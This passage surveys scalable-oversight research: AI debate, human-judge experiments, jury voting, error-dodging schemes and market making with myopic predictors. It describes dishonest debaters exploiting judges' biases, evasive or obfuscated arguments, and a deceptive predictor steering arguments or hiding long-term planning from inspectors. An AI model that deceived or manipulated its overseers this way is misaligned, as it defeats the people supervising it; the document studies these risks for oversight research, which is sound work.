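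Obfuscated arguments are the clearest case against the premise, because they can be easy to build while their flaws are practically impossible to find. Evasion is another case against it. In the early debates at OpenAI, dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question or answered it with a question of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections were still open. Structured rounds made evasion harder, but they don't help when the truth is hard to explain. For example, a lie can fit what the judge already believes, while refuting it may require concepts she doesn't know.

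Some conclusions also depend on weighing many considerations together, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggested that one agent could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by addition, as they do in the adding task. They were unsure whether it works in general.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions debate's assumptions that the two agents have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Using two copies of the same model makes their abilities roughly equal, but it doesn't ensure that either is truthful. If both copies have the same false belief, neither has any reason to challenge it.

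Chen and colleagues propose protocols with a single agent, in which the judge checks a sample of the human judgements that the answer relies on. One version works for tasks that can tolerate some wrong judgements. If it would take errors in at least a tenth of the judgements to change the result, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding an error if the result is false. Other researchers had already proved that no single-agent protocol can work efficiently for every task that depends on human judgement, because sometimes a single wrong judgement can change the result. In the adding task, 100 random checks would miss a single wrong addition about 90% of the time. A debate needs only one check, but the second agent has to find the error and be willing to point it out.

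## How well people judge debates

Even when an agent points out its opponent's error, the judge still has to recognise that the objection is right. The theory of debate assumes that she will, but only experiments can show how often people do. So far, experiments have found modest gains from debate.

### People playing the models

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language when Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). So they proposed testing how well people judge debates by having two people play the models and a third person judge.

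For a good test question, the experimenters must know the answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, but she needs a few facts she can check. A full proof should be too long for one debater to write out, since otherwise there is no need for a debate. The judge also shouldn't be able to spot the liar from hesitation or tone of voice, because a model might show neither.

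In one informal trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. They could describe the picture and draw rectangles on it, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast, though a model might not.

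Another trial used a question from theoretical computer science. A layperson who followed the whole debate decided that the liar was honest, because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected her. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

Researchers suspected that debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who sets a bias aside once someone points it out would reach better answers than she could alone, but one who enjoys hearing her bias confirmed would reach worse ones, because the debaters would learn to confirm it. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether most people were above it.

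Irving and Askell also warned that an experiment has to test whether the winning strategy is honest. If the debaters have had no practice, honesty may win only because they haven't learned to lie well. Later studies have mostly not answered this question, because their debaters were models that followed instructions and had not been trained to win.

### Hidden texts and lone consultants

In an early experiment, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short debates about long stories and found no gain in accuracy, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one debater argues for one answer and no opponent replies. Akbir Khan and colleagues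 found the same with AI debaters and science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges did better than model judges in every version of their experiment.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes such gains to the debaters' ability to show the judge evidence from the passage. This help is useful, but it is the easiest kind to give. Anyone with time to read the passage would not have needed the debate, whereas a person supervising a very capable model might have all the documents and still not understand them.

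Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the right answer only half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. In practice, developers would probably be supervising a model that is right most of the time, and a judge could score well by believing everything it said.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this more realistic case. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with the model scored 69%. People who also read an argument for each answer scored 73%, no better than if they had accepted the model's answers. These "one-turn debates" had no replies, which are the part of debate that is supposed to expose a lie.

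Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam questions from the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer chats, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. But relying on the model when unsure stops working as supervision once the model is more accurate than the person on every subject.

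In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They read GPT-4's answers and then did their own research online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge first gave a verdict and said how confident she was. She then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides (a debate) or one copy that argued for a side chosen at random (a consultancy). She could question the copies in both formats before giving a final verdict. The experiment produced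 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Correct verdicts (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Consultancy, sceptics | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that judges with mainstream views scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered these judges' scores. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

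A lone consultant was persuasive whichever side it took. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one about three quarters of the time when it argued against them, and judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time. Judges changed their minds less often after debates, and the changes were more often for the better. Those with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The main benefit of debate over consultancy was that judges were less likely to abandon correct answers. Debate was no better at changing the minds of people who were confidently wrong. They corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

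The opponent's presence also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone with no information could score 0.25 by always saying "50%", which is better than judges did after talking to a lone consultant.

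### Questions few people know about

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and analysed answers from 507 people, each of whom judged only one debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. About half chose the wrong one. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

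She then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each made three short statements, and chose again. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. As in the COVID-19 study, the consultant changed more minds than the debate, but about equally in both directions. The consultant also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

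A score of 57.6%, or 53 out of 92 people, is modest when guessing gives 50%, and guessing alone could produce it fairly often. The evidence that debate helped is that people corrected 19 answers and made only four new mistakes, which is unlikely to be luck. The final scores after debate and consultancy are nine points apart, too small a gap to be conclusive with groups of this size.

Even the 16-point improvement is probably an overestimate. Two other groups also read debates and answered the same kind of question before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

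Accuracy rose the most among people who began with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4% in the main debate group. They had more room to improve, and most of their answers were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one question helps people answer another. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues say this suggests that the benefit transfers, because the final score is almost the same as in the main group. But the score was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than 13 points either way, so it is still unknown whether people learn anything general from a debate.

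### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to AI judges as well.

| Judge, correct verdicts (%) | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant, while the changes for Gemini and Claude were not. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which don't. But the larger models were far more accurate than people before and after the debates. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates.

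To create AI judges as mistaken as the people, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges are not quite comparable to the people, because a model told to hold a false belief may just be following instructions, while a person who holds one is trying to find the truth. The researchers had also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the two instructions may have conflicted. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a protocol that helps people will also help model judges, but it is much weaker evidence that people are the better judges.

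### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

The debaters in these studies argued in a fairly ordinary way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses techniques designed to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and the judge had not read the story. Each side first described the case, then made its accusation, then gave a rebuttal. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. In 64 of the debates, one side also used one of four techniques:

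- repeating early information so that it would dominate the judge's view of the case (anchoring)
- adding length
- using logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon.

Liu and colleagues applied each technique to the truthful side in some debates and to the other side in the rest, so they could separate the technique's effect from the effect of arguing for the truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

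The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a technique from one side to the other therefore changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was not enough evidence that any was stronger than the others.

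The effect may be larger than it would be in a real debate. Debate relies on opponents to point out each other's fallacies, but Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to any fallacies the rewriting had added. They also kept only versions that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges without moving any the other way. This selected for unusually effective tricks, although training a model to win debates would also select for whatever worked.

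The experiment may understate the danger in another respect, because its techniques were crude and the same for everyone. A trained debater could combine several techniques or adapt them to a particular judge.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a large effect of speaking order. But the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first pair of stories may have been easier to solve. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing each debate in both orders.

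The reasons judges gave may be more useful for improving debate. In the 242 written explanations, judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence, perhaps with a checklist, but they did not test this. It might not help, because better judges may look for physical evidence without being told to, or the easier stories may have contained more of it.

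After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly named the side that had used a technique. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have made them less likely to choose that side, but people who have just voted against a side may also be more likely to call it biased.

### Why the two October studies seem to disagree

In papers published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path to supervising capable AI, while Liu and colleagues call it compromised. Carro and colleagues compared each person's answer before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a trick on one side, but had no group that judged a case without a debate, so their results can't show whether debate left people better or worse informed than before. Reading a debate may well help on average, even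 if one-sided tricks take away some of the benefit.

Debate seems to help people most when they lack a fact that one side can supply. A person who had never heard of Concorde could learn a fact that nearly settled the question about supersonic flight. In the detective stories, both sides worked from the same facts, so the judge had to decide what those facts implied. Liu and colleagues made this harder by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. This pattern fits the earlier gains from hidden texts, but it is less reassuring for disputes in which everyone has the evidence and the difficulty is interpreting it.

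Neither study shows how well people would judge debaters trained to beat them. The human studies also used simple rounds of argument, without cross-examination or prover-estimator debate, the protocols that theorists designed to stop evasive or obfuscated arguments. Irving's 2025 research agenda for The Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI alignment and control, lists trials of both protocols with human participants among its open problems.

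### Errors that voting can remove

Taking a majority vote among several judges can make verdicts more reliable because it removes random slips, as it does for the additions in a tree of workers. It doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share, such as falling for the same trick.

The table below shows this for three invented groups of judges. In each group, a single judge is right 60% of the time.

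| How the errors arise | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge has a 60% chance on every question | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| Judges have an 80% chance on most questions but only 30% on the other two fifths | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Everyone knows the answer to three fifths of the questions and is wrong about the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These groups would look the same in an experiment that reported only the average. In the middle row, a jury of 101 does worse than a jury of three, because the majority of a large jury reliably makes the common mistake. Training could make this worse, because a dishonest debater can learn to steer debates towards the questions that most people get wrong.

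Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and took the majority answer in each. They formed the groups afterwards, and the members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the ordinary majority vote.

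The average combines groups with very different results. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and 44.4% of the time where most had started with the false one. The debate had helped these last groups, which started at 19.4%, but voting could not remove an error that most of their members still shared.

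### The argument over juries

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in a separate 2026 paper that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors ("judge hacking"), and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A trick that works on one person may fail on another with different beliefs or training, so a debater has to find something that persuades most of the jury. Irving's agenda also includes the question of whether researchers could improve supervision by pooling several people's ratings, weighting them by confidence, or letting people talk before they decide.

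The case for a jury therefore depends on how different its members are. Carro and colleagues tested diversity only among AI judges. When panels of seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. The diverse panels also used different demographic profiles, so it is unclear which difference mattered. People vary more than copies of a model, but they can still share a false belief they all learned at school.

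Discussion did not make people more accurate. After reading the debate, the 127 participants talked online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This is a problem for any jury that weights votes by confidence after a discussion. Before discussion, confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But in the same study, lone consultants also made people more confident without making them more accurate, and a debater rewarded for winning weighted votes would have a reason to learn to do the same.

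Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that juries have to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, not just typical ones. Nobody has tested this with people. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed statements to defend, so the debaters had no chance to look for a jury's weak points.

### Working around errors that everyone makes

If people share a mistake, the remaining option is to keep the verdict from depending on it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches a way to do this. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

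One agent, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that marks some questions as ones people get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The system tests the rule on randomly drawn questions to check that it marks no more than a fraction ε of them. If both agents play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the human answers.

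This is a demanding standard. In the adding task, Bob could defeat a correct total by overruling a single correct addition, even though one addition is less than 0.1% of the work. Like prover-estimator debate, the method suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

The harder problem is deciding which questions the error rate ε covers. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally see, trained debaters might bring them questions almost entirely from that 1%. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

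A commenter asked how to measure ε, the allowance for human error, on questions that have no answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would set ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

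## Markets that predict the human's conclusion

In market making, a model called the predictor learns to forecast the opinion a human overseer would reach after hearing all the relevant arguments, whereas in a debate the overseer gives a verdict.

### Forecast, argue, forecast again

For a yes-or-no question, training in *AI safety via market making* works like this:

1. The predictor forecasts the probability that H, the human, will give to "yes" at the end.
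2. A second model, the arguer, writes whatever it expects to change that forecast most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the new argument and makes another forecast.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecast settles or they run out of rounds.
5. H reads all the arguments and states her own probability.

Each model has a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. If p[t] is the forecast after t arguments and h is H's final probability, the losses are

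predictor's loss = −h log p[t] − (1 − h) log(1 − p[t])

arguer's loss = −|p[t+1] − p[t]|

The predictor minimizes its loss by forecasting h, while the arguer minimizes its loss by moving the forecast as far as possible. H's opinion affects the arguer only through what the predictor has learned about her.

In an invented example with three rounds, the question is whether a city should build a transit line. After reading all three arguments, H gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. The arguer's reward is the negative of its loss.

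| Latest argument | Forecast | Predictor's loss | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.63 | |
| The cost estimate leaves out tunnel repairs | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The city has to repair the tunnel even if it doesn't build the line | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| The passenger estimate comes from a slightly denser city | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The predictor can't do better than 0.61 here, because H is still unsure. Its worst forecast came after the first argument, when it didn't account for the reply. After enough similar questions, it should learn to account for such replies and forecast close to 0.70 from the start. The point about tunnel repairs would then barely move the forecast, and the arguer would earn almost nothing by making it. This is why Hubinger expects a well-trained predictor to give H's eventual opinion without anyone having to produce the arguments.

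The method can also handle questions answered in words. The predictor then gives a probability to every text that H might write, and the arguer tries to make the next forecast as different as possible from the previous one. Hubinger thinks this method could cover more possibilities than debate. In a debate, H hears the best case for two answers, whereas here the arguer can raise any answer that might persuade her.

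The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a trader can secretly influence the event. If she raises its probability to 0.70, each dollar she spends on "yes" shares earns her an average profit of 75 cents. If she lowers the probability to 0.10, each dollar spent on "no" shares earns 50 cents. In general, with a price of p and a new probability of a, the profit per dollar is

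(a − p)/p if a is higher than p, or (p − a)/(1 − p) if it is lower

The trader therefore wants to push the probability as far from the price as possible. If the price doesn't move while such traders are active, it presumably already accounts for anything they could do. In market making, the event is H's final opinion, arguments are the way to influence it, and the predictor sets the price. No money changes hands, unlike in Ought's Dialog Market.

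The human gives one opinion for each training question and none after deployment. Developers keep only the predictor after training. Hubinger doubts that the arguer would be useful for anything besides training the predictor, because its goal keeps changing as the predictor learns to expect its arguments.

### Why neither model should plan ahead

Hubinger's scheme resembles an earlier one for people. In Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, a buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a seller who has a lot of evidence but may not share all of it. She can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the seller could select pieces to support either answer. Grace proposes paying the seller each time the buyer changes her mind within a set period. If the buyer were about to settle on the wrong answer, the seller could earn one more payment by showing her the rest of the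 evidence.

The buyer could avoid paying by never admitting that she had changed her mind, so Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act or bet on her stated opinion. The scheme doesn't require the seller to share or even understand the buyer's values, so Grace thinks it would also work for questions about what someone ought to do.

Paul Christiano considered this idea but eventually rejected it, because a seller who plans ahead can earn more by releasing information in small pieces. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.50 and pays in proportion to how far her probability moves. The seller has four facts in favour of "yes" and four against, and each fact changes the odds by a factor of three. If the seller reveals the four favourable facts together, the buyer moves to 0.99, and the other four bring her back to 0.50, for a total movement of about 0.98. If the seller alternates between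 favourable and unfavourable facts, the buyer moves between 0.50 and 0.75 eight times, for a total of 2.00. The seller earns about twice as much, and if the period ends early, the buyer may have seen only part of the evidence.

Hubinger proposes making the arguer myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its reward for the current step. It then gains nothing by saving anything for later, so it should immediately reveal everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction.

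The predictor has to be myopic too. Its forecast affects which argument the arguer chooses, and that argument may affect H's conclusion. A predictor that optimised for later rounds could make a misleading early forecast to steer the arguer towards arguments that make H easier to predict.

Rewarding a model one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will optimise for only one step. Hubinger therefore proposes inspecting both models during training. Developers would ask the predictor what H would conclude about a model's behaviour and penalise signs of longer-term planning. They would have to catch this planning early, because a predictor that was already deceptive would be a poor source of information about itself.

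Hubinger considers this the most important advantage over debate. A good debater must plan several statements ahead, so an inspector would need to find out whether its plans extend beyond the end of the debate. In market making, any plan that covers several steps is a warning sign, and checking for one should be easier. The advantage is real only if developers can detect planning inside a model and train it away, and Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew whether his methods for doing so would work.

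Myopia does not stop the arguer from lying, so Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate. The arguer can question saved copies of itself about earlier arguments. If the answers expose a lie, H should disregard the earlier argument. The forecast then moves back, and the arguer earns a reward for the correction.

### Adding numbers by quoting the predictor

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in the comments on *AI safety via market making* that applies to the adding task. Suppose each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. H can check each argument, but she has no reason to believe a claim about the sum of 512 numbers. She would have to read 1,023 arguments to reach the total, whereas a debate needs only about ten steps.

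The difference arises because H, in market making, has to reach the right conclusion herself from the arguments in front of her. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, and she can rely on the opponent to dispute a wrong subtotal. Shah compared this to the difference between PSPACE, which debate can settle in theory, and NP, where the judge has to check a complete answer herself.

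Hubinger replied that the arguer could quote the predictor's answers to other questions. H would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answers for its two halves are x and y, and x + y = z.

H can check the single addition in the second argument. If the predictor gives the wrong total for a pair of numbers, the arguer can profit by pointing out the correct total, so the predictor learns to add pairs. The same reasoning applies to lists of four, eight and so on up to 1,024. Once the predictor has learned these, it gives the correct total immediately, and H never has to check more than one addition per question.

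Hubinger changed the proposal so that the arguer could ask the predictor about anything, not just the current question. This let him extend the proof to every yes-or-no question that some computer program is certain to answer eventually. That goes far beyond what debate can settle in theory, but the proof assumes that training has removed every error the arguer could benefit from.

Shah mainly worried about what would happen before the predictor was perfect. Early in training, the arguer could quote a wrong subtotal, and H would treat it as correct. Her final answer would then train the predictor to make another mistake. In the adding task, the predictor can learn short lists first, and H can check the shortest directly. For other questions, it may be unclear which sub-questions are simpler, and arguments could even support each other in a circle.

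Another commenter thought that correct answers would gradually spread from simple questions to harder ones. If the arguer persuaded H of a wrong total in one round, it could profit in the next round by quoting a simpler calculation that gave the right total. H would have good reason to prefer the simpler calculation if she knew that a partly trained predictor makes fewer mistakes on short lists. Hubinger also suggested training directly on some of the sub-questions, so that the answers H relies on would get human feedback too.

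H also has to ignore other tempting arguments. Shah gave the example of an arguer that claims to have drawn two numbers, 20 and 30, at random from a list of 100, and so estimates that the list adds up to 2,500. It actually chose two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. If H gives this argument even a little weight, the arguer has a reason to use it. Hubinger replied that the arguer would no longer have this reason if another argument could change H's mind back.

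Quoting the predictor seems to answer the objection about length, at least for arithmetic. But H now trusts subtotals that she can't check, and no opponent has had a reason to challenge them in front of her. The accuracy of these subtotals depends on how well training went on every shorter list.

### Ten coins out of a thousand

Shah then gave an example in which training might never reach the truth. H wants to know how many coins in a large collection show heads. The predictor and the arguer can see every coin, but H can see only the ones the arguer shows her. She estimates the total as the number of heads she has seen plus half the number of coins she hasn't seen, which is sensible if the arguer chooses coins at random.

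Suppose 620 of 1,000 coins show heads, and the arguer can show H ten of the coins. H initially estimates that there are 500 heads. Each head she sees raises her estimate by 0.5, and each tail lowers it by the same amount. If the arguer picks coins at random, she will end up at about 501 on average. An accurate predictor will therefore forecast about 501, even though it has access to the true count of 620. The arguer's next coin can't be predicted, so each coin still moves the forecast by about half a head and earns the arguer a reward.

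Shah suspected that training could fail even when there were few enough coins for the arguer to reveal them all. If the arguer always revealed everything, the predictor would learn to give the true count from the start, and the arguer would earn nothing. The arguer could earn more by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing, so that the predictor could never predict with certainty what H would see.

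Hubinger replied that a myopic arguer would not do this, by which he meant one that treats the predictor as fixed and chooses whatever will move the current forecast most. It ignores how its own habits have shaped what the predictor expects. Shah worried that training might not produce such an arguer. He guessed that the method would not reliably reach the truth even with unlimited data, and considered writing a simple program to test this.

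H could solve the coin problem like the adding task, by accepting the predictor's count for each half of the collection. Shah agreed that a suitable strategy existed but thought it unreasonable to expect H to find one for every question. His criticism seems fair, because the method is meant for questions that H doesn't know how to approach.

### When an opinion stops changing

A forecast may stop changing because H would have heard everything that matters, or because the arguer can't think of anything else that would persuade her. In the second case, the stable forecast is weak evidence that she is right. For example, an arguer that doesn't know about a flaw in the transit plan can't raise it, and the forecast will settle without accounting for it.

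H may also be more easily persuaded by a false argument than by any true one, even after hearing every reply. Hubinger accepts that market making shares this problem with debate. Grace's scheme has a similar limit, because it works only if the buyer might change her mind when she sees all the evidence. If she would never accept a particular truth, the seller can't earn anything by showing it to her.

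One commenter described a more extreme possibility, in which the first argument persuades H to adopt a confident answer and read nothing else. No later argument could change her mind, so the forecast would settle immediately. The arguer would earn a large reward for moving the forecast a long way in one step.

Some opinions might settle only after much more discussion than training allows. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people were still debating centuries later. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns what H thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on her background and temperament. Hubinger intended training to continue until the forecast settled, but he could not say what a trained predictor would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

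A stable opinion is better evidence that an answer is correct for some questions than for others. If H wants to know whether a shorter journey is worth the disruption of building a transit line, her settled view after hearing every argument may be close to what a correct answer means. But the sum of 1,024 numbers doesn't depend on her opinion, so she could settle on a wrong answer.

### Rewarding information that improves a decision

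The arguer's reward depends on how far the forecast moves, even if it moves away from the truth. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, one fact raises a buyer's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, and its missing context then lowers the estimate to 0.2. In market making, the fact could earn the arguer 0.3 and the context another 0.2, unless the predictor had already foreseen the correction. Rewarding usefulness instead of movement doesn't solve the problem if the buyer decides too early what was useful.

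Their example measures the value of a forecast with a logarithmic score, which rewards people for giving a high probability to what happens. The table below shows how much the buyer would expect each piece of information to improve her score, first when she has just read it and then when she knows both the fact and its context.

| What the seller provides | Her new estimate | Value judged immediately | Value judged with both facts |
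|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The context, after the fact | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the buyer pays immediately, the fact alone earns about seven times as much as the fact with its context. If she waits to pay until she has heard everything, she can see that the fact alone made her forecast worse.

The marginal value mechanism, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose for training AI systems, makes her wait. Copies of the same model take turns adding information, and each can also choose to add nothing. After each turn, H records the decision she would make at that point. When no copy has anything worth adding, she uses everything she has learned to judge how good each of those decisions was. The reward for the nth copy is

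reward[n] = value of decision n − value of decision n−1 − cost of the nth piece of information

They say this extends market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. It also changes the incentive, because a copy that moves H in the wrong direction now loses reward if a later copy corrects the mistake.

The number of copies has to be open-ended. One copy's gain is not another's loss, so a fixed group could cooperate to increase their combined reward. If the number is open-ended, another copy could always join and expose them.

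Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analysed what happens if every copy chooses its best move, knowing that all later copies will do the same. The first copy provides information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent. In the example above, it would provide the fact and the context together. This is attractive because H would get the corrected version straight away. However, the result assumes that H updates her beliefs perfectly, and later copies will correct only mistakes they profit from correcting.

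Their own counterexample shows how costs can prevent the truth from coming out. H has to choose between two options, A and B. The better option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. She initially prefers A, but B is actually better. There are three relevant pieces of information:

- The first suggests that B is better and costs little to provide.
- The second seems to refute the first and also costs little.
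- The third refutes the second, which shows that B was better after all, but it costs 100.

If the first copy argues for B, the second can earn a reward by raising the cheap objection. No copy will answer it, because answering would cost 100 for a benefit of 1. The first copy therefore does better by staying silent, and H chooses A.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such cases can't exceed the cost of defending the truth. This guarantee would be useful when correct answers are cheap to defend. In this example, it would only limit H's loss to 100 on a decision worth 1. The problem would be worst for technical questions where a one-sentence objection takes a book to answer.

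### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

No published experiment seems to have trained a predictor and an arguer on people's final opinions. The closest test with people is a 2019 trial in which forecasters predicted what a researcher would conclude. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes it as an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment.

The researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, was known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, including one that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research, and gave their reasons and sources in comments. The more a forecast improved on the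 group's combined prediction, the more the forecaster earned.

Van Nostrand had only six hours for research, so she investigated eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. Because the forecasters didn't know which eight, they had a reason to take all ten seriously. In principle, they could have predicted her views on 100 claims while she checked only a few, and her judgement would still have influenced every forecast.

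The forecasters predicted her conclusions much better than her own three-minute estimates did. Their combined forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, where 0 is perfect, which is roughly like giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Her initial estimates scored about −4, which is like giving it a 5% or 6% chance. A second group, recruited from an online platform for small paid tasks, also scored about −4, but they spent less effort and didn't know whose opinion they were predicting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first group's skill mattered.

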